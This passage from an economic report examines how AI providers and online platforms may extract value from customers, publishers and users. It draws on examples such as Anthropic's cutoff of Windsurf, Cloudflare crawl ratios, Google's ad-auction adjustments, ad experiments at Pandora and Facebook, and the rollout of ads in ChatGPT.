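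Windsurf, a coding assistant that relied on Anthropic's Claude models, lost most of its access to them in June 2025. Its chief executive, Varun Mohan, said it had less than five days' notice, according to DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf's access to Claude*. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said the main reason was that OpenAI was reportedly buying Windsurf, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and added that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and preferred to use it for lasting partnerships.

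Both reasons are plausible. But when SpaceX, which develops the rival Grok models, took control of the coding tool Cursor in 2026, Anthropic kept supplying it. IDC (2026), a market research firm, suggests that Anthropic wanted to keep its access to SpaceX's computing capacity. If so, a rival's ownership doesn't alone determine whether Anthropic supplies a customer, and a customer with something to offer in return gets better treatment. This is IDC's inference, though, and Anthropic may have kept supplying Cursor because it had more capacity to spare than a year earlier.

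Cutting off a customer isn't extraction under the definition used here, because the provider loses the revenue, but the threat of a cutoff can make extraction easier. Most companies in VentureBeat's survey needed weeks to replace a model, so a customer that might get five days' notice has reason to accept a worse contract.

A simple count of cut-offs would mislead. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for everyone after a White House directive barred foreign nationals from using them, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported. That affected far more customers than the Windsurf decision but had no obvious commercial motive. Shortages can also make service worse. When Claude users complained of poor performance in April 2026, some suspected that Anthropic was rationing computing power. Anthropic told Fortune (2026)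 that demand had stretched its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours. It would help to compare response times for outside coding tools with those for the provider's own. If only the outside tools slow down during a shortage, the provider is using the shortage to favour itself.

Cases where a provider starts competing with its own customers are easier to count. Spellbook, for example, found itself competing with Anthropic's Claude for Legal. To find other cases, a regulator could take, say, a provider's 50 largest API customers and check, for each one, whether the provider now sells a product for the same task to the same kind of buyer.

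| Among the 50 largest API customers of 2026 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Face a competing product from their supplier | 10 | 20 |
| Their share of the 50 customers' spending | 25% | 60% |
| Of those facing one, moved at least half their spending elsewhere | 4 of 10 | 3 of 20 |

The figures in the first two rows could rise because the provider's products are good, and buyers of legal or coding software may gain from an extra competitor. The third row is more worrying because the share of affected customers that moved most of their spending elsewhere fell from 40% in 2026 to 15% in 2028, so more firms were competing with a supplier they couldn't easily leave.

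The list of the 50 largest customers has to stay fixed. If the regulator picked a new top 50 each year, a customer that the provider had driven out of business would drop off, and the figures would improve. "The same task" is also hard to define when a general assistant can do many kinds of work. Only the provider knows who its largest customers are, so it would have to give the list to a regulator or an auditor in confidence.

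### Publishers and the pages crawled per visitor

Publishers supply AI providers with text and mostly want readers in return. Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a large number of websites, can see both sides of this exchange, and it compares them in a ratio:

crawl-to-refer ratio = pages a company's bots fetch ÷ visits that company's services send back

A higher ratio means publishers get less back. Google's search engine has long had a low ratio because its results are mostly links. The AI companies' ratios were much higher in 2025, and since then some have risen and others have fallen.

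| Pages crawled per visitor sent | First week of August 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | nearly 50,000 | 484 |
| OpenAI | 887 | more than 484 |
| Perplexity | 118 | 4,049 |

The 2025 figures are from Cloudflare itself, and the later ones are from *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026), a summary of Cloudflare's data by the software vendor SEOmator. It isn't safe to take these figures at face value and conclude that Anthropic's treatment of publishers has improved a hundredfold, or that Perplexity's has become much worse since January, when its figure was 111.

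Over the year to August 2025, about 80% of AI crawling collected text for training models and only 18% was for search, according to PPC Land. Crawling for training sends no visitors to websites, so it raises the ratio of pages crawled to visitors sent. Suppose a company's search crawler fetches 100,000 pages and its assistant sends 1,000 visitors, a ratio of 100. If the company then fetches another 900,000 pages to train a new model, the ratio rises to 1,000, although its assistant still sends publishers 1,000 visitors. When the crawling for training ends, the ratio falls back to 100, but publishers are no better off.

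Cloudflare can also undercount visits because it relies on the referrer, a label that browsers normally send to a website to show which page the visitor came from. SEOmator reports that ChatGPT's links stopped passing the referrer in 2026. If 600 of 1,000 visits lose this label, the ratio rises by 150% even though the publisher has as many readers as before. This makes it hard to tell whether OpenAI really fell behind Anthropic.

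Even Google's figure for a single month is uncertain. For July 2025, Dataconomy (2025) gives 9 pages per visitor and PPC Land gives 5.4, from two Cloudflare series that nobody has reconciled. Search Engine Land describes a ratio that rose from about 3 to 30 by April 2025 and was back near 3 by mid-July. A warning set at 20 would have gone off by April and been withdrawn by mid-July. The average also obscures differences between industries. Cloudflare found that companies' ratios differed much less on news sites than across the web as a whole.

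The ratio would be more useful if Cloudflare counted only search crawling and assistants labelled their links. A publisher would learn most from the number of visits per 1,000 answers that use its work, but only the AI provider knows how many answers do.

Crawling also has a direct cost. Dataconomy cites a developer whose client's cloud bill doubled because of AI bots. Publishers can block these bots, and Search Engine Land reports that websites fully blocked AI crawlers more often than any other kind in 2025. A site loses no visitors by blocking a training crawler. Blocking a search service's crawler is a harder choice because the site may lose the readers it still has, and a provider could use that risk to extract value.

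Some publishers would rather have money than visitors. Jason Kint, who runs the publishers' trade body Digital Content Next, relays a claim by A.G. Sulzberger, publisher of *The New York Times*, that less than 1% of investment in AI goes to the content that trains it (Kint, 2026, *A $500 billion reminder of how the duopoly wins the internet*). Sulzberger's newspaper would gain if the share went up. The figure also doesn't show whether the payments are fair, because the share would halve if investment in chips and power doubled in a year, even if publishers' work contributed as much as before.

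A better measure would compare what a publisher receives with what it loses. Suppose a magazine loses 200,000 visits a month to AI answers, each visit is worth two cents in advertising, and a licence pays the magazine $3,000 a month. The licence covers 75% of the $4,000 loss. If the lost visits grew to 300,000 and the payment stayed the same, it would cover only 50%, but a regulator who looked only at the contract would see no change. The calculation requires the contract, which is usually private, and an estimate of how many visits the magazine would otherwise have had, which is open to argument.

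Free copies further weaken the publishers' position, because a developer who can get an article from an archive has less reason to pay its author for it. In June 2026, Digital Content Next sent a legal notice to Common Crawl, which keeps a large public archive of web pages that AI developers use.

### Charging for results

Most AI customers pay for the tokens they use, whether or not the work succeeds. Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wrote in January 2026 that licensing, intellectual property agreements and prices tied to outcomes would "share in the value created". On a podcast, she gave the example of a drug developed with OpenAI's technology, where OpenAI would get "a licensed portion of all its sales", according to 1001rss' *OpenAI's finance chief just dropped some hints*. The headline of Efrati's article in The Information, *OpenAI Plans to Take a Cut of Customers’ AI-Aided Discoveries*,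 alarmed some users. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI researcher, replied that Friar meant partnerships with large organisations and that OpenAI would not claim individuals' discoveries, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*.

Paying by result has gone further in ordinary office work. In August 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works* relayed a report that some of OpenAI's largest customers pay only when its AI completes a job, such as handling a support request from start to finish. OpenAI has not announced the arrangement, and the prices are not public.

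When an AI provider charges per result, say 50 cents for each support request its AI resolves, customers benefit because the provider bears the cost of failure. But this pricing also separates what customers pay from what the work costs.

| Per 1,000 requests | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Requests resolved | 700 | 900 |
| Customer pays | $350 | $450 |
| Computing cost | $100 | $50 |
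| Provider's gross margin | 71% | 89% |

The price per resolved request stays the same while the provider's cost for each one falls from 14 cents to less than 6. The customer is happy to see more requests resolved. As with Apple's flat 30% commission, the unchanged price may mean that customers have become unable to leave.

Royalties on discoveries would need a different test. Suppose OpenAI waives $1 million in fees on each of 20 drug projects, and the only one that succeeds eventually pays OpenAI $20 million. That customer has paid twenty times the normal fee, but OpenAI has only broken even across the 20 projects. To judge the royalty, an observer would also need records of the failed projects, which nobody is likely to write about.

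PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lets Some Customers Pay Only When AI Performs* notes that it can be hard to tell whether savings come from the AI or from the customer's own efforts. If a firm cuts support requests by a third by rewriting its help pages, a contract that gives the provider a share of all savings would pay the provider for the firm's work.

### What outsiders can see so far

| Number | How outsiders can learn it | Record by December 2026 |
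|---|---|---|
| Fee on purchases through ChatGPT | Merchants and reporters, since OpenAI posted no rate | 4% in January, none on Wallet purchases in November |
| Commission on apps in ChatGPT | OpenAI's terms for developers | None where users pay on the developer's own site |
| API customers facing a rival product from their supplier | Launches are public, but customers' spending is in private contracts | Individual cases |
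| Pages crawled per visitor | Cloudflare publishes it | Figures since early 2025, with breaks in how it counts visits |
| Payments to publishers | Mostly private contracts | No comparable series |
| Price per result | Private contracts | First reported deals at OpenAI in August |

Only the crawl ratio has a long enough record to show a trend, and much of its movement reflects training schedules and missing labels. The other rows are baselines for later comparison. If OpenAI introduces a commission on Wallet purchases or apps, that alone would be only a weak warning, because running a store costs money and other stores charge far more than 4%.

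The share of merchants who pay the fee would be more informative than the rate. When OpenAI charged 4% in early 2026, at most a few dozen Shopify merchants had joined, and the rest lost little by staying away. If OpenAI charged 4% again in 2028 and nearly all of them paid, that would show they had more to lose by refusing, either because ChatGPT had become much better at finding them customers or because their customers no longer shopped anywhere else.

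## Does more advertising give warning? Search and social feeds

Google's search engine and Facebook are free to use, so any increase in the attention rents they collect should appear in their advertising rather than in a fee. Both companies have run experiments on how users respond to ads, and two American judges have recently considered how much such evidence can show about market power.

### How ads moved up Google's page

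Google began selling text ads through AdWords in 2000, and most of them appeared in a column to the right of the search results. Ads above the results had a coloured background, which Google replaced in 2013 with a small yellow label on each ad. In February 2016 it removed the right-hand column from desktop pages and raised the maximum number of ads above the results from three to four for searches that suggested someone wanted to buy. A desktop redesign in January 2020 gave ads a plain black "Ad" label where ordinary results now had their site's icon, and many users complained that they could no longer tell ads from results.

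After the 2016 change, a desktop page could hold seven text ads instead of 11, but the number above the first unpaid result rose from three to four and that result moved further down the page. Counting every ad on the page would therefore have given the wrong signal.

Neither count reflects the change in labels. A researcher could show people screenshots from different years and ask them to point out the ads. If 10% mistook an ad for an ordinary result in one design and 30% did so in the next, Google would be earning more from mistaken clicks on ads, even with the same number of ads.

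### Higher prices on an unchanged page

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in *United States v. Google* that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads sold alongside it. By 2020 about 90% of American searches went through Google. Mehta's opinion describes how the company raised the prices advertisers paid, mainly through methods that did not require more ads on the page.

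Google auctions its ad positions each time someone makes a search that advertisers want to reach. In simplified form, it multiplies each advertiser's bid per click by the share of people it expects to click, and ranks the ads by the resulting score. The winner pays just enough per click to stay ahead of the runner-up. An adjustment that Google called "squashing" raised the runner-up's predicted click rate, so the winner had to pay more. Suppose two shops compete for the top position:

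| | Before | After squashing |
|---|---|---|
| Shop A, the winner: bid × predicted click rate | $5 × 10% = 0.50 | $5 × 10% = 0.50 |
| Shop B, the runner-up: bid × predicted click rate | $4 × 5% = 0.20 | $4 × 8% = 0.32 |
| What A pays per click | 0.20 ÷ 10% = $2.00 | 0.32 ÷ 10% = $3.20 |

People searching see the same two ads in the same order, but A pays 60% more for each click.

Google also began sometimes swapping the top two ads at random when their scores were close. An advertiser that wanted to guarantee first place then had to outbid its rival by more. Mehta found that Google raised prices gradually so that advertisers would mistake the increases for normal auction fluctuations, and that it did not consider its competitors' prices. Advertisers could see their own bills but not the adjustments behind them, which is presumably why Mehta's 2025 remedy requires Google to disclose material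 changes to its auctions.

Mehta also relied on a 2020 internal study in which Google concluded that it would not lose search revenue if it made its search results significantly worse. He reasoned that a company that can lower quality without worrying about losing users has the same kind of power as one that can raise its price.

Google's study is much stronger evidence than a count of ads. When ad load rises over five years, the ads, the ordinary results and the rival search engines all change too, so nobody can tell why users stayed. The study estimated how much a single change for the worse would cost the company. Revenue is an imperfect measure, though, because people who get poor results may search again or click an ad instead, which could support revenue for a while even if they were growing dissatisfied. Outsiders learned about the study only because the government had sued.

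### Users who learn to ignore ads

Google knew long before 2020 that its quick tests could mislead it. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015), written by three Google employees, describes how they measured "ads blindness", in which people who see many poor ads become less likely to click on any ad.

They showed one group of browsers a changed set of ads, typically for about three months, while another group saw the usual ones. Then both groups saw identical pages. Any remaining difference in how often the two groups clicked had to come from what the first group had learned during the test.

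They had to wait until the end to learn anything, so they added another group. Each day they picked a new random set of browsers to see the changed ads for that day only. By comparing these with the browsers that had seen the changed ads for weeks, they could track the habit as it formed. Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level and then settled. The change depended on ad quality, with better ads making people more willing to click.

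To see why this matters for revenue, suppose Google shows 20% more ads, and users click a quarter less than usual once they have adapted.

| Per 1,000 searches | Usual ads | More ads, first week | More ads, after users adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads shown | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Share of ads clicked | 3% | 3% | 2.25% |
| Revenue at $1 a click | $30 | $36 | $27 |

The change would look good in a one-week test but lose money afterwards. Google found strong effects of this kind on smartphones and cut the number of search ads there by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business.

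Google already handled more than 80% of American searches, but it still cut its ad load without a strong rival pushing it to. A falling ad load therefore doesn't prove that competition is working, since the company may just have misjudged what was profitable.

Their method measures clicks, not whether people stop using Google. A user who has learned to skip the ads may be only slightly worse off, while the advertisers at the top of the page get less attention than before.

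### Listeners who take more than a year to leave

*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Pandora, an American internet radio service, on how ads affect use of the service. The experiment covered almost 35 million listeners between June 2014 and April 2016. Nine groups, each with 1% of listeners, heard three, four or six ad breaks an hour in Pandora's mobile app, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per break. A larger control group kept the usual schedule of four breaks an hour with an average of 1.5 ads per break.

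The schedules ranged from 3 to 12 ads an hour, but the heaviest group heard only about twice as many ads as the lightest. Pandora didn't always have a suitable advertiser for a slot, and it played ads only between songs. A warning based on ad load should therefore use the number of ads people heard, which may be very different from the number scheduled. The number heard can also rise without any change in the schedule if more advertisers buy slots.

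Listeners who got more ads spent fewer hours and days on Pandora, and in the final month they were less likely to listen at all. The effect after 21 months was three times as large as a one-month experiment would have shown. If, for example, 10% more ads reduce listening by 4% in the first month, advertising revenue rises by 5.6%, since 1.10 × 0.96 = 1.056. If the loss of listening then grows to 12%, revenue is 3.2% lower than before the change.

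More ads also led more people to buy Pandora's ad-free subscription. In a later experiment on more than seven million users, *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* found that the full effect on subscriptions appeared in under six months, while the full effect on listening took more than a year. Rising sales of an ad-free plan might therefore be an earlier sign of trouble than falling use, though sales would also rise if the plan improved.

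Outsiders would struggle to find any of this without an experiment. When Goli and colleagues applied standard statistical methods to Pandora's ordinary data, some of the results had the wrong sign, suggesting that more ads would reduce subscriptions when more ads actually increased them.

The results probably understate how much listeners respond to ads, because the experiment changed only the mobile app, which accounted for about 80% of listening. The results may overstate how much users of other services respond, because listeners can't scroll past an audio ad that interrupts a song.

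### Facebook users who value the service the same with and without ads

Companies that run thousands of tests often leave a small group of users out of all of them to measure the combined effect of their changes. At Facebook, this group also saw no ads. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis says he and his colleagues "stumbled upon" the group and realised it gave them the experiment they wanted.

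Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, studied 53,083 Facebook users, some from a random 0.5% of users who were shown no ads and some who saw ads as usual. They measured how much people would have to be paid to give up Facebook, using choices with real consequences to encourage honest answers. The median was about $32 a month, and the two groups did not differ significantly. In an earlier version of the study, they ruled out ads reducing the median user's value from Facebook by more than 10%, or about $3.18 a month. They think either that people don't mind ads much or that ads bring offsetting benefits, such as helping people find products.

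But their method may have missed a real loss. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), discussed below, reports that Facebook users who saw no ads spent 7% more time on it. If people's valuation of Facebook had risen in proportion, the difference would have been about $2.24 a month, too small for their study to detect reliably. Yet that would add up to about $2.7 billion a year for every 100 million users.

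Ads may also have driven away the people who disliked them most. Suppose five people value Facebook without ads at $10, $20, $32, $40 and $60 a month, so the median is $32. Ads reduce the value by $3 for each of them, and the person who valued it at $10 leaves. The other four now value Facebook at $17, $29, $37 and $57, so the median is $33. Everyone is worse off, but a survey of the remaining users would show a slightly higher median. It isn't clear whether enough people left Facebook for this to matter.

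The comparison also can't detect costs that reach both groups. If shops raise prices to pay for Facebook ads, people who never see those ads pay more too. Four of the study's seven authors worked at Meta, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues state on their title page. That is a reason to want outsiders to be able to repeat the experiment, though not to dismiss it, since it was careful.

### The level of advertising that suits users and the level that suits the company

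The results from Google and Pandora imply that short tests understate the harm from extra ads, so a company relying on such tests will probably show too many, by mistake rather than as a strategy. A company that discovers the mistake has a reason to show fewer ads, as Google did on phones.

The best number of ads may still be above zero. Google kept half of its mobile ads, and research that Proserpio and Wilbur cite suggests that people use a search engine less when it shows fewer ads.

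But the most profitable number of ads can be higher than the number that suits buyers and sellers. Among the studies that Goli and colleagues review, Moshary (2024) found that sponsored listings took sales from unpaid ones and reduced total transactions, but the platform still gained because its advertising income exceeded the commissions it lost. Learning about users' long-run behaviour would not lead that platform to remove the ads. A warning sign has to detect this second kind of excess, and a simple count of ads can't distinguish it from the first.

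### What the court made of Facebook's rising ad load

The Federal Trade Commission argued that Meta had a monopoly over apps for keeping up with friends and family. Facebook and Instagram are free, but the FTC claimed that Meta had in effect raised their price by making them worse, partly by steadily increasing ad load, which the court defined as the share of posts that are ads. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025.

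Boasberg accepted that users dislike ads. In one Instagram survey, the top two complaints were both about seeing too many ads, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told his board that ad load was a "tax". But the dislike seemed slight. Meta estimated that cutting teenagers' ad load by 80% would make them use Facebook only 3% more often. European users could pay €7.99 a month for apps without ads, and fewer than one in 10,000 did.

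The low European demand is consistent with a moderate dislike of ads as well as with none. If ads cost the median user at most about $3 a month, as the Facebook experiment suggests, few people would pay more than twice that to avoid them.

Boasberg's main point was that the number of ads means little unless their quality is also considered, because an ad for something a person wants is less of a burden than an ugly and irrelevant one. Meta said in an internal presentation that it would increase ad load only when ad quality was rising, and the rate at which people bought or subscribed through its ads had risen steadily. He added that if Meta could have profited from today's ad load years ago, it would have introduced it then, so the increase must reflect better ads.

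The evidence on purchases is good, but the last step of the argument is weak unless users were as free to leave in the past as they are now. If leaving has become harder, the most profitable ad load rises even when neither the ads nor the service has improved, as in the earlier example of an assistant whose users have stored years of history in it. A young platform may also show few ads to attract users, then add more once it has grown.

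The FTC also pointed to Meta's surveys, in which users' opinions of the company had fallen. Boasberg thought the surveys mostly measured reputation. Scores rose when Zuckerberg promised to give away much of his wealth, and they varied widely between countries where the apps were the same. The witnesses who gave this explanation worked for Meta, but the differences between countries are hard to explain any other way. A satisfaction survey is therefore a poor substitute for an ad count, at least if it asks about the company rather than the product.

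The finding that Meta sets ad load separately for each user matters more for tracking it. Meta shows more ads to people it expects to cut their use least in response. Boasberg treated this as ordinary price discrimination, like a cinema's student discount, and held that it showed only the limited power over price that almost every business has.

That may be right in law, but earning more from the users least likely to leave is close to what extraction means here, unless they get something extra in return. The company's average would not show it, just as Uber's average pay would not show that it makes different offers to different drivers. The later Pandora experiment found that moving ads between listeners could raise subscription profits without reducing advertising profits, possibly leaving listeners worse off.

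The average ad load can also move when no setting has changed. Meta shows fewer ads on Reels, its short videos, than in other parts of its apps. Suppose the main feed has 20 ads per 100 posts and Reels has 10. If Reels grows from 20% to 60% of what people view, the average falls from 18 to 14, even though the ad load in each part of the app is the same as before.

Comparing ad loads within one company may not show where users are least able to leave. The FTC thought that Reels had fewer ads because it competed with TikTok, while Meta faced little competition for posts from friends. But according to PPC Land's *Federal court dismisses FTC antitrust case against Meta*, Stories had a lower ad load than the main feed, even though it had the highest share of friends' posts of any Facebook feature.

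The court found it impossible to believe that users would prefer the Facebook and Instagram of ten years ago. Even so, it accepted that the apps might be better with more competition, but said direct proof of this was hard to find.

Mehta had such proof about Google, or something close to it, in the 2020 study. Users responded weakly to a change in quality in both cases, but the judges drew opposite conclusions. Worse search results clearly harm users, so a weak response suggests that they have nowhere better to go. In the Meta case, it was disputed whether extra ads harm users much, so a weak response could mean either that users were stuck or that they hardly minded. Boasberg also had evidence that large numbers of people were turning to TikTok and YouTube.

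Timing also counted against the FTC. *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025), a summary by the law firm Skadden, calls timing critical to the decision because the FTC had to prove that Meta was currently breaking the law or was about to. The FTC sued in 2020, and by the start of 2025 TikTok had more than 170 million monthly users in the United States. Even if a rising ad load had correctly signalled a monopoly in 2015, it would have been of little use to a court deciding the case ten years later.

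### How ad load performs on the four tests

| Test | Ad load | A company's own long experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Changes before the harm is visible | Passes for users, since it moves before most of them react. Fails for advertisers, whose prices can rise without it | Passes, if the company runs them before making a change |
| Separates extraction from harmless causes | Fails: better ads also raise it, and a monopolist may cut it | Better, but also needs evidence of where users could go instead |
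| Outsiders can observe it | Partly: researchers can count ads, but each user may see a different number | Fails, unless a court or the company publishes them |
| Hard to manipulate | Fails: a company can use fainter labels, larger ads or higher auction prices | Partly: the company chooses what to test and for how long |

For users, the lead time is probably about a year, judging by how slowly Pandora's listeners responded. To use that year, outsiders would have to count ads regularly and know whether the ads had improved.

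Google's history offers a much longer warning only if we look just at the ads above its results and ignore the fall in the total count and the recent halving on phones. The fourth ad above the results appeared more than four years before the government sued in October 2020, and about eight and a half years before Mehta's ruling. The same measure would also have given a warning about Facebook, where the court found no monopoly. Ad load gave no advance warning of the higher prices that Google's advertisers paid, because Google could raise prices without changing the number of ads.

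## Advertising in AI assistants

In October 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising "a last resort for us as a business model", according to Localogy's *Ads Arrive in ChatGPT* (2026). Sixteen months later ChatGPT began to show ads.

### Ten months of ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) said logged-in adults on the Free plan and on Go, a low-cost paid plan, would see ads, while subscribers to more expensive plans would not. Free users could avoid ads by accepting fewer daily messages. Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’* reported that by May, American advertisers could reach logged-out users.

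The business has grown quickly since then.

| 2026 | Annualised advertising revenue | Advertisers | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late March | $100 million | over 600 | 1 |
| 31 August | $1 billion | about 20,000 | over 40 |
| 21 October | not announced | over 100,000 | 89 |
| Before the holidays | $2 billion | not announced | not announced |
| After Cyber Monday, 30 November | $3 billion | not announced | not announced |

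The October figure for advertisers comes from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, which counts everyone who has ever run a campaign, including those who have since stopped. Sources disagree about the number of countries. OpenAI gives 89, while The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83. AiSeek's *OpenAI adds 26 markets to ChatGPT advertising rollout* (2026) notes that PYMNTS gave both 89 and 80. OpenAI's total is probably right, because The Information also reports 63 countries for September, and adding the 26 new ones gives 89.

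The last two revenue figures come from Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, as reported in EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). An annualised rate scales up a short period to a full year, so a shopping holiday inflates it, and the $2 billion rate is the safer guide. That is about a twentieth of OpenAI's total revenue, up from a fortieth in August.

### How OpenAI chooses an ad

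Advertisers can describe the conversations in which their product would be relevant, but OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, explains that these descriptions don't guarantee that an ad will appear. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), OpenAI's system finds matching ads by turning the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning. A language model also suggests ads based on the conversation. An auction then weighs each bid by the ad's relevance and charges the winner a price that depends on the runner-up.

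Google's search auction works in much the same way. If someone asks ChatGPT for a week of quick dinners, a meal-kit company that bids $4 a click with a relevance score of 0.6 would beat a kitchenware shop that bids $5 with a score of 0.3, and would pay $2.50 a click. OpenAI has not published its exact formula, but any such auction helps users by keeping out less relevant ads that bid more. The auction also lets OpenAI raise prices by raising the runner-up's score, as Google did with squashing.

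OpenAI promises to label ads in ChatGPT, keep them separate from answers and never let them influence those answers, and never show advertisers anyone's conversations. It also said at launch that it would not show ads to people it believed were under 18 or place ads near topics such as health and politics.

The design supports the first promise, because the system that selects ads runs separately from the one that writes replies. An advertiser's payment is therefore unlikely to change the wording of an answer as ChatGPT writes it. Slower influences are harder to rule out, since OpenAI could train a later model to steer conversations towards purchases more often without any particular advertiser paying for it. The promise also presumably doesn't cover Sponsored Agents, which OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced as a test in September. People who click an ad can chat with an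 agent that the advertiser sponsors.

### What Google, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Anthropic do

Google says it chooses ads for AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, based on both the person's query and the text of the summary (cited in Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026, *Monetizing Intelligence*). Microsoft has designed ad formats for its Copilot assistant and uses signals from the conversation to make the ads more relevant.

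Meta uses what people tell its AI features to personalise ads across its apps. If someone tells Meta's assistant that they are moving house and then sees five ads for removal firms on Instagram, a count of ads in the assistant's answers could still be zero. A fair comparison between companies would have to include ads that a conversation helped to select, wherever they appear.

Elon Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that companies would be able to pay to appear in suggestions from Grok, the assistant made by his company xAI. OpenAI's rules would not allow this, because the company promises to keep paid suggestions out of its answers.

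Anthropic shows no ads in Claude and ran a Super Bowl commercial criticising ads in AI products. Forgoing ads costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because Anthropic earns most of its money from metered use and has far fewer free users to pay for. The commercial isn't a binding commitment, but outsiders would easily notice a reversal.

### Ad load in a conversation

Unlike a page of search results, a conversation has no fixed length, and most of it may have nothing to do with shopping. At least four measures of advertising are possible, and one can rise while another falls. In an invented example, an assistant's users double in a year, each conversation has four answers, and ads appear only beside answers about purchases, with at most one ad per answer.

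| | First month | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 | 200 |
| Answers | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Answers about purchases | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| Ads shown | 400 | 700 |
| Ads per 100 answers | 4 | 3.5 |
| Share of conversations with an ad | 14% (350 of 2,500) | 12% (600 of 5,000) |
| Share of purchase answers with an ad | 20% | 28% |
| Advertising revenue per user | $0.20 | $0.28 |

Ads per 100 answers and the share of conversations with an ad both fall because people now use the assistant for more homework and coding. But the share of purchase answers with an ad rises. Revenue per user also rises, partly because the price of an ad has gone up from 5 cents to 8 cents, a change users can't see. The share of purchase answers with an ad is therefore probably the best of the four measures for detecting a change in how the provider treats users.

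Somebody has to decide which answers are about purchases, and OpenAI's figures show how much the definition matters. EMARKETER's *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks* reports an OpenAI executive's figure that 20% of weekly users show "commercial intent". TechWyse's *OpenAI Adds AI-Generated Ad Creation to ChatGPT Ads Manager* attributes to another executive a figure of roughly 20% of queries. A person who asks 50 questions a week, one of them about running shoes, would be counted among the users in the first figure, but only one of their 50 questions would count towards the second.

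WrittenlyHub's *OpenAI Called Ads a Last Resort* reported in spring 2026 that about 85% of eligible users could see ads but fewer than 20% did on any given day. This is the closest published figure to an ad load, but it measures reach, so someone who saw one ad counts the same as someone who saw ten.

### A rough estimate from the published totals

At the end of August, ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users and was earning advertising revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, or about $1 per user. PPC Land's *ChatGPT ads finally leave the US* gives the launch price as $60 per 1,000 views. At that price, $1 billion buys about 16.7 billion views a year, or 320 million a week, so an average user would see one ad about every three weeks. If that user gets 20 answers a week, the ad load is about 1.6 ads per 100 answers.

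This estimate could easily be several times too low. By August most campaigns paid for clicks or results instead of views, and the price of a view has probably fallen since the launch. At $20 per 1,000 views, the same revenue would require three times as many ads. The billion users also include people on plans without ads, teenagers and people in countries where OpenAI had not yet started advertising. If only half of the billion could see ads, each of them would see twice as many as estimated. The two corrections together would raise the estimate to almost 10 ads per 100 answers. The figure of 20 answers a week is also a guess.

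The same calculation for the weeks before the holidays, with $2 billion and 1.2 billion users, gives about $1.67 per user, two thirds more than in August. OpenAI had started showing ads in dozens of new countries in the meantime, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that users who already had ads saw more of them. Revenue per user would be far more informative for a single country where ads have run for some time.

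### Why better answers can make ads worth more

Ji and colleagues model a provider with no rivals that sets the answer quality, amount of advertising and price of each plan. Higher quality can mean a better model, more computation per answer or a larger allowance, and each further improvement costs more than the last. Advertising reduces the quality that users experience, because they trust the answers less or hold back private details that would have improved them. The provider doesn't know how much any individual values quality, so it offers several plans and lets people choose.

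Such a provider might give some people no useful service if it relies only on subscriptions. Suppose 100 users value one extra unit of quality at 1 cent, 2 cents and so on up to $1. Giving that unit to the user who values it at 30 cents brings in 30 cents. But it also makes the cheaper plan more attractive to the 70 users who value quality more, so the provider has to charge each of them a cent less to keep them from switching to it. The provider would lose 70 cents to gain 30. If the extra quality also brought in 50 cents of advertising from the 30-cent user, the provider would be 10 cents ahead before computing costs, so it might offer a useful service.

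Better answers could bring in more advertising because a capable assistant understands what someone needs. When someone asks about a desk, a more capable assistant may also learn that the room is small, the person is tall and the budget is $200, so it can choose an ad that the person has reason to click. This is plausible, but Ji and colleagues assume it in their model and don't measure it.

Advertising does not help everyone in the model, and it can raise the price even for subscribers who never see an ad. Ads reduce what users of the middle plans, which carry some ads, will pay for quality, so those plans become worse than they would be without advertising. People on the ad-free plan then have a weaker alternative, and the provider can charge them more for the same service. The ad-free price alone would not explain this increase, so it is worth also recording what the cheaper plans offer.

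A moderate limit on ads can leave users better off overall than either a ban or no limit. The limit makes the cheaper plans more useful, while a ban removes revenue that helps pay for them.

When computing gets cheaper, the provider improves its answers. It also shows fewer ads on plans with some ads, because ads now spoil a more valuable service, and it gives more people an ad-free plan. Advertising revenue may still rise, because each ad shown to the remaining users is worth more. In this simplified example, 600 users see the full number of ads, 300 see fewer and 100 see none.

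| | Before | Small fall in computing cost | Large fall in computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads shown to the 300, compared with the full number | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Revenue per user who sees the full number | $10 | $10.50 | $14 |
| Revenue from the 600 | $6,000 | $6,300 | $8,400 |
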